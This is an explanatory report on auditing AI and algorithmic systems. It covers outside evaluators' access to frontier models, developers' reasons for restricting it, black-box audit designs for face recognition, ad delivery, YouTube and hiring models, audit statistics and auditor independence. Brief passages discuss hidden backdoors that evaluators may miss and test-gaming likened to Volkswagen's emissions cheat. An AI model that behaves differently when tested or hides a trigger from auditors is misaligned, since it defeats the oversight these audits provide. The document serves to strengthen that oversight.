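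### What outside evaluators receive

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that includes. To help fill this gap, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and proposes three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

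| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, how its safeguards work and perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, responses of the safety filters | How the developer ran its internal tests, settings for tools and outputs | At least 20 business days |
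| AL3 | All internal activity and gradients, direct access to the safety filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum the code requires, although they accept that others may interpret the code differently. Evaluators have often had less access than that. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. When the nonprofit evaluator METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's own tests agreed with its findings, OpenAI supplied a statement that the tests did not contradict them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had more access, receiving several versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and details of known weaknesses. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access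 on a closed model, though they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

Having more of one of the three parts of access does not easily make up for lacking another. Evaluators who have only a week can make little use of a thousand pages of internal results. An evaluator who has studied all the training data but cannot see the model's internal activity may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

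Access labels can also mislead. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues allow it only at levels close to white-box. Two reports of "grey-box" audits could describe different work, so readers need a list of what the auditors could do. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to disclose the nature of their access, along with their methods and terms.

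Outside evaluators' access has begun to widen since September 2026, when the heads of several frontier developers committed to letting them work inside their companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that earlier outside tests mostly used external interfaces before a model's release, so they did not cover how developers use their models internally. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

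### Why developers limit access

Some of the developers' reasons for limiting access are commercial. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and competitors would benefit from knowing how the developer did it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Even limited access can reveal secrets. Researchers have worked out part of a closed model's internal dimensions from its output probabilities.

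Security and privacy are stronger reasons for developers to be cautious, because leaks could hurt other people. Stolen weights or a description of how safeguards work could help criminals, and training data may contain personal information that privacy law protects. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work, and presents deep access for outside evaluators as the alternative.

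Developers may also fear liability, which makes other companies reluctant to be audited, because deeper access might reveal weak performance, careless risk management or copyrighted training data. If a developer says only that information is "sensitive", outsiders cannot tell which reason applies.

Auditors also have test questions to keep secret. A developer that sees them can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would then mean little. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and behaved differently on the road. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

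### Secure access and its costs

The most direct solution is to bring auditors to the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Auditors on site can explore freely, and the weights never leave the building. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a version of this, in which six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The developer has to screen and supervise visitors and assign staff to help them. The arrangement also has drawbacks for the auditors, who work on machines the developer controls and may become friendly with the people they are assessing.

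Another option is staged access, in which a developer gives auditors more access when the stakes are higher. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. This saves effort on low-risk models, but someone has to estimate the risk before the audit that is supposed to measure it. If a developer underestimates a new model's risk, auditors will get less access and be less likely to catch the mistake.

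At any stage, developers can let auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Someone has to build an interface flexible enough for tests nobody has thought of yet, and decide which requests are safe. Sharing a small sample of the weights may be harmless, but some calculations that combine weights with the model's internal activity could let an auditor reconstruct the model. Auditors also need a way to appeal when the developer rejects a request.

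Privacy-preserving computation would reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that can run an auditor's test on a developer's model without showing the test to the developer or the model to the auditor. In the trial that Bucknall and colleagues describe, the enclave could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties had to be online at once. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. Such methods still need to become more efficient for large models, and the auditing proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the developer see the whole test.

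A neutral intermediary could instead see both sides' secrets and tell each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

For now, on-site review is the most practical way to run an open-ended investigation, because auditors can follow up on surprises without waiting for new tools. Bucknall and colleagues also identify an easier improvement that developers could make immediately, which is to give each version of a model an arbitrary identification number. This would help auditors and users check that they have the same version without revealing how it works.

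### Time, people and expertise

Wider access helps auditors only if they can use it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says. Staff can explain which of several conflicting test results the company relied on, or why it dropped a planned safeguard.

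The health study shows that this is an overstatement, because the researchers found a serious flaw and its cause without interviewing anyone at the company that made the score. But they were investigating a single score whose purpose was clear, and two of the four had posts in hospital medical departments, so they knew which laboratory results indicated serious illness. Auditors of a frontier developer face many interacting systems and internal records they may not know how to interpret. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they do not understand.

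Developers can sometimes supply expertise that evaluators lack. METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic later said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from deeper access and better information. The evaluators might spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would keep their tests private and their judgement independent.

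According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have to rely on existing tests and cannot rerun those that go wrong. A longer audit may delay a release and takes up more of the developer's staff time. It also gives the developer more time to change the model while the evaluators work, so the version released may be one they never tested.

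## Testing a system from the outside

Journalists and academics who audit a company without its cooperation usually have only black-box access, and most of their audits use one of four designs.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | Collects cases with known answers, including enough from each group, and compares error rates | Whether the system makes more mistakes for some groups | The cases may be easier than those in real use |
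| Paired test | Submits inputs that differ in only one attribute, such as a name | Whether that attribute changes the result | Misses bias that works through other details |
| Automated accounts | Programs accounts to behave like a chosen kind of user | What a platform shows to someone who behaves that way | Few real people may behave that way |
| Donated data | Asks real users to share what they saw, often through a browser extension | What people actually encounter | Volunteers may be unusual, and their own choices affect what they see |

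Auditors also face practical obstacles. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) note in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* that platforms may forbid automated collection in their terms of service, block accounts that look fake, or demand a phone number for each new account. Some platforms offer researchers an official data feed, which saves work, but auditors then have to check that the feed matches what users see.

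### A balanced set of faces

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face in a photograph as male or female (*Gender Shades*, 2018). Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned people. In one US government set of 500 people, only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a program could have misclassified all of them and still scored over 95%.

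Buolamwini and Gebru built a new dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high share of women, and most of their members had skin at the light or dark end of the range. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers preferred skin type to race because racial categories vary between countries and each covers many skin colours. They counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker", which reduced the effect of labels that were off by one type.

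The table shows the share of faces that each program misclassified.

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by skin type alone would have hidden the worst failures. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, including 34.5% of the women and 0.7% of the men. Across the three programs, darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces and between 61% and 72% of the errors.

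The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the South African members, who included both lighter- and darker-skinned people and whose portraits were consistently good. Among them, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

The full set includes about 270 darker-skinned women, so each error rate for them has a margin of roughly five or six percentage points either way. That margin is too wide to rank IBM against Face++, but far too small to explain the difference between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The cause of that difference is less certain because Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the training data. They suggest that skin colour may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that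 data. They also expected higher error rates outside the test, since the portraits were well lit and most people faced the camera.

### Who sees a job advert

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an advert, and Facebook decides which of those people see it. Facebook runs an auction for each advertising space on a user's screen, considering both the advertisers' bids and its own prediction of how the user will respond. An auditor can study this process by buying adverts.

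For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts. They ran the job adverts they were comparing at the same time, with the same budget and eligible audience, so the adverts faced the same competition and differed only in content.

Facebook reported viewers' sex and location but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. They uploaded a list of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's region indicated the viewer's race. For housing adverts, they repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case people in different places wanted different homes.

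Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was up to 90% male and 72% white. Adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached audiences that were up to 85% female, and adverts for taxi driver jobs reached audiences that were up to 75% Black. The Black share of the audience for housing adverts ranged from 51% to over 72%.

Facebook might have produced these differences by responding to users' clicks, showing each advert to more people like those who had clicked on it. To test this, Ali and colleagues took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them about 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the image data was still in the file. Among all US users, the audience was 58% men for the "male" squares and 44% men for the "female" ones. Users could not have reacted to a difference they could not see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the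 images and choosing audiences accordingly.

Facebook could still argue that more of the men in the audience were qualified for lumber work, since US employment law lets advertisers favour people with qualifications that a job genuinely requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed an audit to address this defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They advertised pairs of real jobs that required similar qualifications but were at companies that employed very different shares of women.

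One pair of adverts was for delivery jobs at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. A platform that chooses viewers only by their qualifications should show both adverts to the same mix of men and women, while one that has learned from who does each job now should show the Instacart advert to more women. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

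The researchers compared the share of women among the viewers of each advert, *s*₁ and *s*₂, using a standard test:

Z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[ *s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of each advert's viewers, and *s* is the share of women among all viewers. If the platform treats both adverts alike, Z will fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time.

Imana and colleagues ran each pair with three separate audiences on both Facebook and LinkedIn. All nine comparisons on Facebook showed a significant skew, but only one on LinkedIn did, with a Z of 2.15. The LinkedIn result could easily be chance, because nine independent tests of an unbiased platform would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time.

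In those runs, the researchers had asked the platforms to find people likely to respond, so Facebook could have argued that it was following the advertiser's wishes. They reran the Facebook adverts with the instruction to reach as many people as possible. The skew shrank, but for every job it was still significant in at least two of the three runs.

This audit deals with the qualification defence without information about individual users' qualifications. It depends on the two jobs in each pair being as similar as they appear, and three pairs are a small sample of the job market. It also leaves open how the law applies to a platform rather than an employer. The US Department of Justice settled with Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing adverts in 2022. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen,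 2025), Meta had to develop a non-discriminatory alternative and pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act.

### Imitating YouTube's users

Auditors often use automated accounts, called sock puppets, to find out what a platform recommends. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), for example, used them to audit YouTube in Kyrgyzstan. The researchers set Kyrgyz as the preferred language in Firefox browsers and programmed them to open the homepage, search for terms and watch videos. The program saved every recommendation from the homepage, search results, sidebar and autoplay. The researchers ran the program on machines in Kyrgyzstan and used each sock puppet only once, so that one test could not influence the next.

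Auditors who use automated accounts decide exactly what each account does. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter, notes that these accounts therefore reveal how an algorithm behaves without interference from users' own activity. However, the results may apply to very few real users.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 political videos for 30 seconds apiece, all from one of five categories between "very left" and "very right". The researchers recorded its homepage, then had it follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row. They estimated each video's slant from the Twitter users who shared it, by counting how many left-wing (*L*) and right-wing (*R*) public figures those users followed:

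slant = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched the sock puppets' training. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right sock puppets, and very left-wing for 58% of the very-left ones. The videos became barely more extreme as the sock puppets followed the recommendations. The average slant of the right-wing videos that very-right sock puppets watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. An earlier version of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), used stronger language, reporting that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content".

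The published study also counted recommendations from channels that other researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations, yet more than 32% of the sock puppets encountered at least one. The two figures are compatible because a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives a 33% chance of at least one such video. The sock puppets had watched only political videos, mostly from one side, so the 32% does not estimate how many people on YouTube encounter such channels.

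Studies of real users give a different impression. Haroon and Chhabra's version cites an analysis of 915 people's browsing histories in which 9.2% had watched a video from an extreme channel, but fewer than 1% of the recommendations people followed led to such a video. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) describes an audit of data donated by users in which people with high levels of racial resentment saw more extremist content, typically because they had subscribed to extremist channels. The weakness of these studies is that browsing histories show what people watched, but not what they would have watched without YouTube's recommendations.

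*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches. It used the viewing histories of 125 people from a representative US panel, chosen to include many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one taking the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

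On average, the accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real viewers they were compared with. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts switched from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. After about 30 videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but they stayed on the homepage longer.

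Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube recommends partisan videos to partisan viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the videos such viewers chose for themselves were even more partisan than the recommendations. These findings are compatible, but the second study is better evidence on whether the algorithm makes viewers more extreme, because it compares recommendations with what people chose. Someone who reads only the first study could easily conclude that the algorithm does. Such viewers were also rare in the second study's sample, where only about 1% of the panel's viewing histories consisted mostly of far-right news.

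Still, the second study does not clear YouTube completely. The real histories were partly shaped by earlier recommendations, so researchers cannot tell from them what people would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. The study covered only desktop viewing, and it took place after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce the spread of what it called borderline content. Earlier claims about radicalisation may have been true of the earlier system, which nobody can now test.

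### How many tests are enough

An audit can have a good design and still be too small. Suppose a hiring tool selects a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of another. The number of people an auditor needs from each group is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This assumes the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For selection rates of 30% and 24%, the formula gives about 855 people per group. The earlier hiring example had those rates but only 400 white and 250 Black applicants, too few to distinguish the gap from chance. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more people, about 3,550 per group for rates of 30% and 27%.

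LinkedIn's apparently clean result is good evidence against a large skew, but it can't rule out a small one. In one run, LinkedIn showed the Domino's advert to 241 men and 233 women, and the Instacart advert to 194 men and 232 women. Women made up 49% of the first audience and 54% of the second, which is the direction Imana and colleagues would expect from a biased platform. Z is only 1.59, so the difference could be chance. But they would have needed nearly 1,400 viewers per advert to detect a real gap of that size reliably, and with the numbers they had, they would more likely than not have missed it. LinkedIn also withheld the location of over 40% of the adverts' viewers, so the researchers could not infer the sex of those people.

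A different calculation applies when an auditor looks for failures and finds none. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand. For a chatbot that has a million conversations a day, that would mean 1,000 failures daily. This estimate holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If an auditor writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, the system's answers to the rewordings may be so similar that the audit is worth little more than 30 tests. The true failure rate could then be as high as about 10%.

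### Changing the test along the way

Both calculations assume that the auditor decides what to test, and how many times, before starting. Many auditors instead try a few inputs, notice a weakness, look more closely at it and stop when they have seen enough. This finds problems efficiently, but it invalidates an ordinary significance test. An auditor who checks 20 groups for a difference, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result even if the system treats everyone alike. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who checks for significance after every new observation is certain to find it eventually.

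Their solution treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a developer states that its model gives correct answers at least 90% of the time for every sizeable group of questions. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against this. To set the odds, the auditor picks a worse accuracy to compare with the claim, such as 70%. A wrong answer is three times as likely at 70% accuracy as at 90%, so it triples the money. A right answer is seven ninths as likely, so it reduces the money to seven ninths:

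money = $1 × 3^(wrong answers) × (7/9)^(right answers)

On average, the auditor breaks even if the model's accuracy is exactly 90%, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, and loses money if it is higher. No way of choosing bets or deciding when to stop can turn fair bets into an expected profit, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore reject the developer's claim with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Five wrong answers in 14 tests would be enough, because they bring the total to about $25.

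The auditor can choose each group of questions based on all the earlier answers, but must then draw the question at random from that group. The group must make up a minimum share of all questions, which Zhou and colleagues set at 5% in their experiments. A single strange prompt that someone wrote to break the model doesn't qualify, though it may still reveal a serious flaw.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but as little as 58% in some categories. An automated auditor that learned from each answer soon concentrated on the weak categories. It needed fewer tests than auditors with a fixed sampling plan to show that the pipeline fell below the 83% target. In simulations where the auditor was told in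 advance where the weakness was, 15 to 25 tests were often enough.

The method also has a rule for declaring that a system has passed, but how reliable a pass is depends heavily on the auditor's skill. The auditor first decides how many tests to run in search of a weakness, and can declare a pass only after running them all. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness, because they rarely looked in the right place. The calculations were correct, but a pass meant only that this particular auditor had failed to find a problem. The experiments used automated auditors, so they don't show how well the method works for human auditors.

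### Language models that rate job applicants

Tests that resemble real use are especially hard to choose for general-purpose models. The 3/*n* limit applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor sampled. If an auditor sends 3,000 short questions in English and finds no problems, that gives little evidence of how the model handles long conversations or questions in Swahili. Real conversations would be a better source of prompts, but the auditor would have to get them from the developer or from users willing to donate them.

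Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, made their test realistic by using real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, which they obtained through a public records request. They selected the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They gave the text to a language model, along with the job requirements, and asked it to rate each applicant from 1 to 5.

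A simple comparison of the ratings that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave each racial group was inconclusive. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if only those rated 5 advanced, but worse if a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, and any real difference might have reflected the applicants' qualifications.

The researchers therefore ran a paired test. They made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They replaced the applicant's college with one chosen at random from three similar universities, because the original might have revealed race or sex. This produced 6,408 applications for each model from only 801 people, so the researchers accounted for the similarity between versions when calculating their margins of error. They also checked that the models detected the changes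 by asking them to state the applicant's race and sex.

All eight models dated from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. In general, they rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination.

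These checks make it unlikely that the result came from one oddly worded prompt. They don't show that the same bias would appear in other jobs, and some studies of language models have found bias in the opposite direction. Employers who want to know whether a current model is fair would have to test it with their own instructions and applicants.

Even then, changing names can miss discrimination, just as a paired test would have missed the bias in the health score. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the applications, but a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text, such as a previous job or a way of speaking more common in one group.

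## Internal reviewers, hired auditors and the question of independence

Gaebler and colleagues could change the name on a job application and see how a language model's rating changed, but they could not delay the model's release or ask its engineers what had gone wrong. A developer's own staff can do both, but they work for the company whose product they are judging.

### How an internal audit runs

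Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a five-stage procedure for auditing a product while the company is still developing it. They borrowed much of it from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where inspectors expect a paper trail. Auditors check the product against the company's own stated principles, such as fairness or privacy.

| Stage | What the auditors do | What it produces |
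|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and whom it could affect, with little or no testing | An ethical review and a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built which part, interview them, and start listing ways the system could fail | A map of the people involved, interview records and a ranked list of possible failures |
| Collecting documents | Check that engineers have recorded how the model works and where its data came from | A completed checklist, plus any missing documents |
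| Testing | Try inputs designed to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results and a chart rating each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers | A repair plan, a file of key decisions and a summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During mapping, the auditors note that the booth could fail autistic people, or people from cultures where people are expected to look serious in photographs. The documents then show that only 22% of the people in the training photos are over 46. The company might respond by retraining the model on more varied faces and leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

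The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could result in a child's death. Here the audit might lead the company to suspend or cancel the project.

Managers can stop an audit, or make it pointless, at several stages. The company decides which systems to audit, and the procedure doesn't cover that choice. During mapping, the auditors depend on other teams for interviews and documents. After the reflection stage, the auditors present their findings to the company's leaders, who decide whether to launch, and the auditors can't veto that decision. The procedure also leaves open how large a gap between groups is acceptable, so a company could decide that after seeing the results, as the DNA laboratories did.

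Because the clients are invented, the proposal shows what a careful internal audit would involve, not how many problems one would catch.

### Twitter's image-cropping tool

An internal review at Twitter began with complaints from the public. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the site's automatic photo previews showed a lighter-skinned person and cropped out a darker-skinned one. Individual examples could not show a general pattern, and one user's more systematic test had only 92 trials.

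Twitter's image-cropping software predicted how strongly each point in a picture would attract people's gaze (its saliency) and cropped around the highest-scoring point. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, tested the software on photographs of celebrities, whom they sorted into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They ran 10,000 trials for each of the six possible pairs of groups. In each trial, they placed a random photo from one group beside a random photo from the other and recorded which person the software chose.

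If the software treated two groups alike, each would win about half the time. It clearly favoured women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people. White women beat Black men 63.5% of the time. The reported margin of error was one percentage point, but that covers only chance in which photos were drawn from the collection. The collection had only 213 photos of white women, so the result is less certain for white women in general.

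The staff also looked for causes. When they scored each photo separately and compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women over Black women shrank, so the software was responding to the whole picture and not only to the face. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out more, but Yee and colleagues called this explanation speculative. They were more confident about a design flaw. The software always used the single highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference between two people's scores made it choose the same person every time anyone posted that picture.

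Users had also complained that the tool focused on women's bodies. The staff checked 100 photos of each sex and found at most three in each set where the crop missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt. They acknowledged that measuring the size of any such effect would take a larger study.

Yee and colleagues published their results, their code and instructions for rebuilding the photo collection. They recommended that Twitter stop cropping by saliency, partly because of the statistics and partly because the software would still determine how people appeared in users' photos even if it selected every group equally often. Twitter's phone apps began showing most photos uncropped in the same month.

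In August 2021 Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who could find other harms in the published code. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the model tended to score them higher when he made them look younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned. Other entrants reported that it disadvantaged people with white hair and favoured Latin script over Arabic. Twitter's staff had investigated what users complained about, mainly race and sex, and their criteria did not include age, weight or script. The outsiders could find these problems quickly because the staff had already released the code.

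### When a company dislikes the findings

Twitter let its employees publish an unflattering result, but other companies have not, according to Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *Outsider Oversight*. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that turned out to be central to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Hiring an outside firm does not necessarily solve the problem. When the consultancy ORCAA audited the hiring software company HireVue, HireVue controlled how the results reached the public.

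Internal auditors may also favour problems that are easy to measure. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of focusing on fairness more than on privacy, misinformation or whether the product worked. A company's staff tend to think first of customers and regulators. A firm that sells policing software, for example, will hear from police departments long before it hears from people in the neighbourhoods they patrol.

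These examples show why it matters that someone outside the company can publish without permission. They can't be used to estimate how often companies bury findings, because they became known when someone leaked, complained or was dismissed, and the findings that companies bury successfully never become public.

Outsiders can miss things too, even when they have no stake in the result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had independence and access to commercial face recognition programs, but it tested them for years without comparing their accuracy across racial groups. It made that comparison only after Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

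Internal reviewers are better placed to prevent harm when managers want to hear about it, because most external audits start after launch. External reviewers matter most when a finding would be expensive for the company. Whether a hired auditor can combine these strengths depends on how much the client's money influences the report. That influence is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing what an honest report would have contained.

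### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factory audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit. Until 2009, every plant hired and paid its own auditor. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence.

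Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so auditors could make money only by skipping some of the measurements.

For Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the regulator let researchers change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new rules had four parts:

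- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks more closely earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

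The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to repeat readings at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with the colleges' under both sets of rules.

For soot and dust from boilers, auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would be unlikely to attract attention. The table shows approximate results for all pollutants.

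| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

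Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings varied). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. An honest report put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten plants had its water or electricity cut off at least once as a punishment.

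The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from paying for a favourable report on the side. Repeat checks alone would still let auditors win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment alone would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

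Software differs from factory emissions, which in Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant. A second team there could measure the same chimney ten days later, and a second software auditor could likewise expose invented results by rerunning a test on the same version of a model. But many weak software audits contain no invented results. Under New York's hiring law, for example, a pooled ratio can be reassuring, and anyone who repeated the calculation would get the same number. Changing who pays the auditor would reduce the temptation to choose the most flattering method, but only stricter criteria would rule that method out.

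Gujarat also had around 40 audit firms able to do the work and a regulator that punished bad results. Without such penalties, an honest audit would give a company less reason to change. Still, the experiment is a serious warning for any scheme in which companies choose and pay their auditors, because certification, limits on repeat business and the threat of losing a licence had all failed to keep auditors honest.

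### Yearly audits of large online platforms

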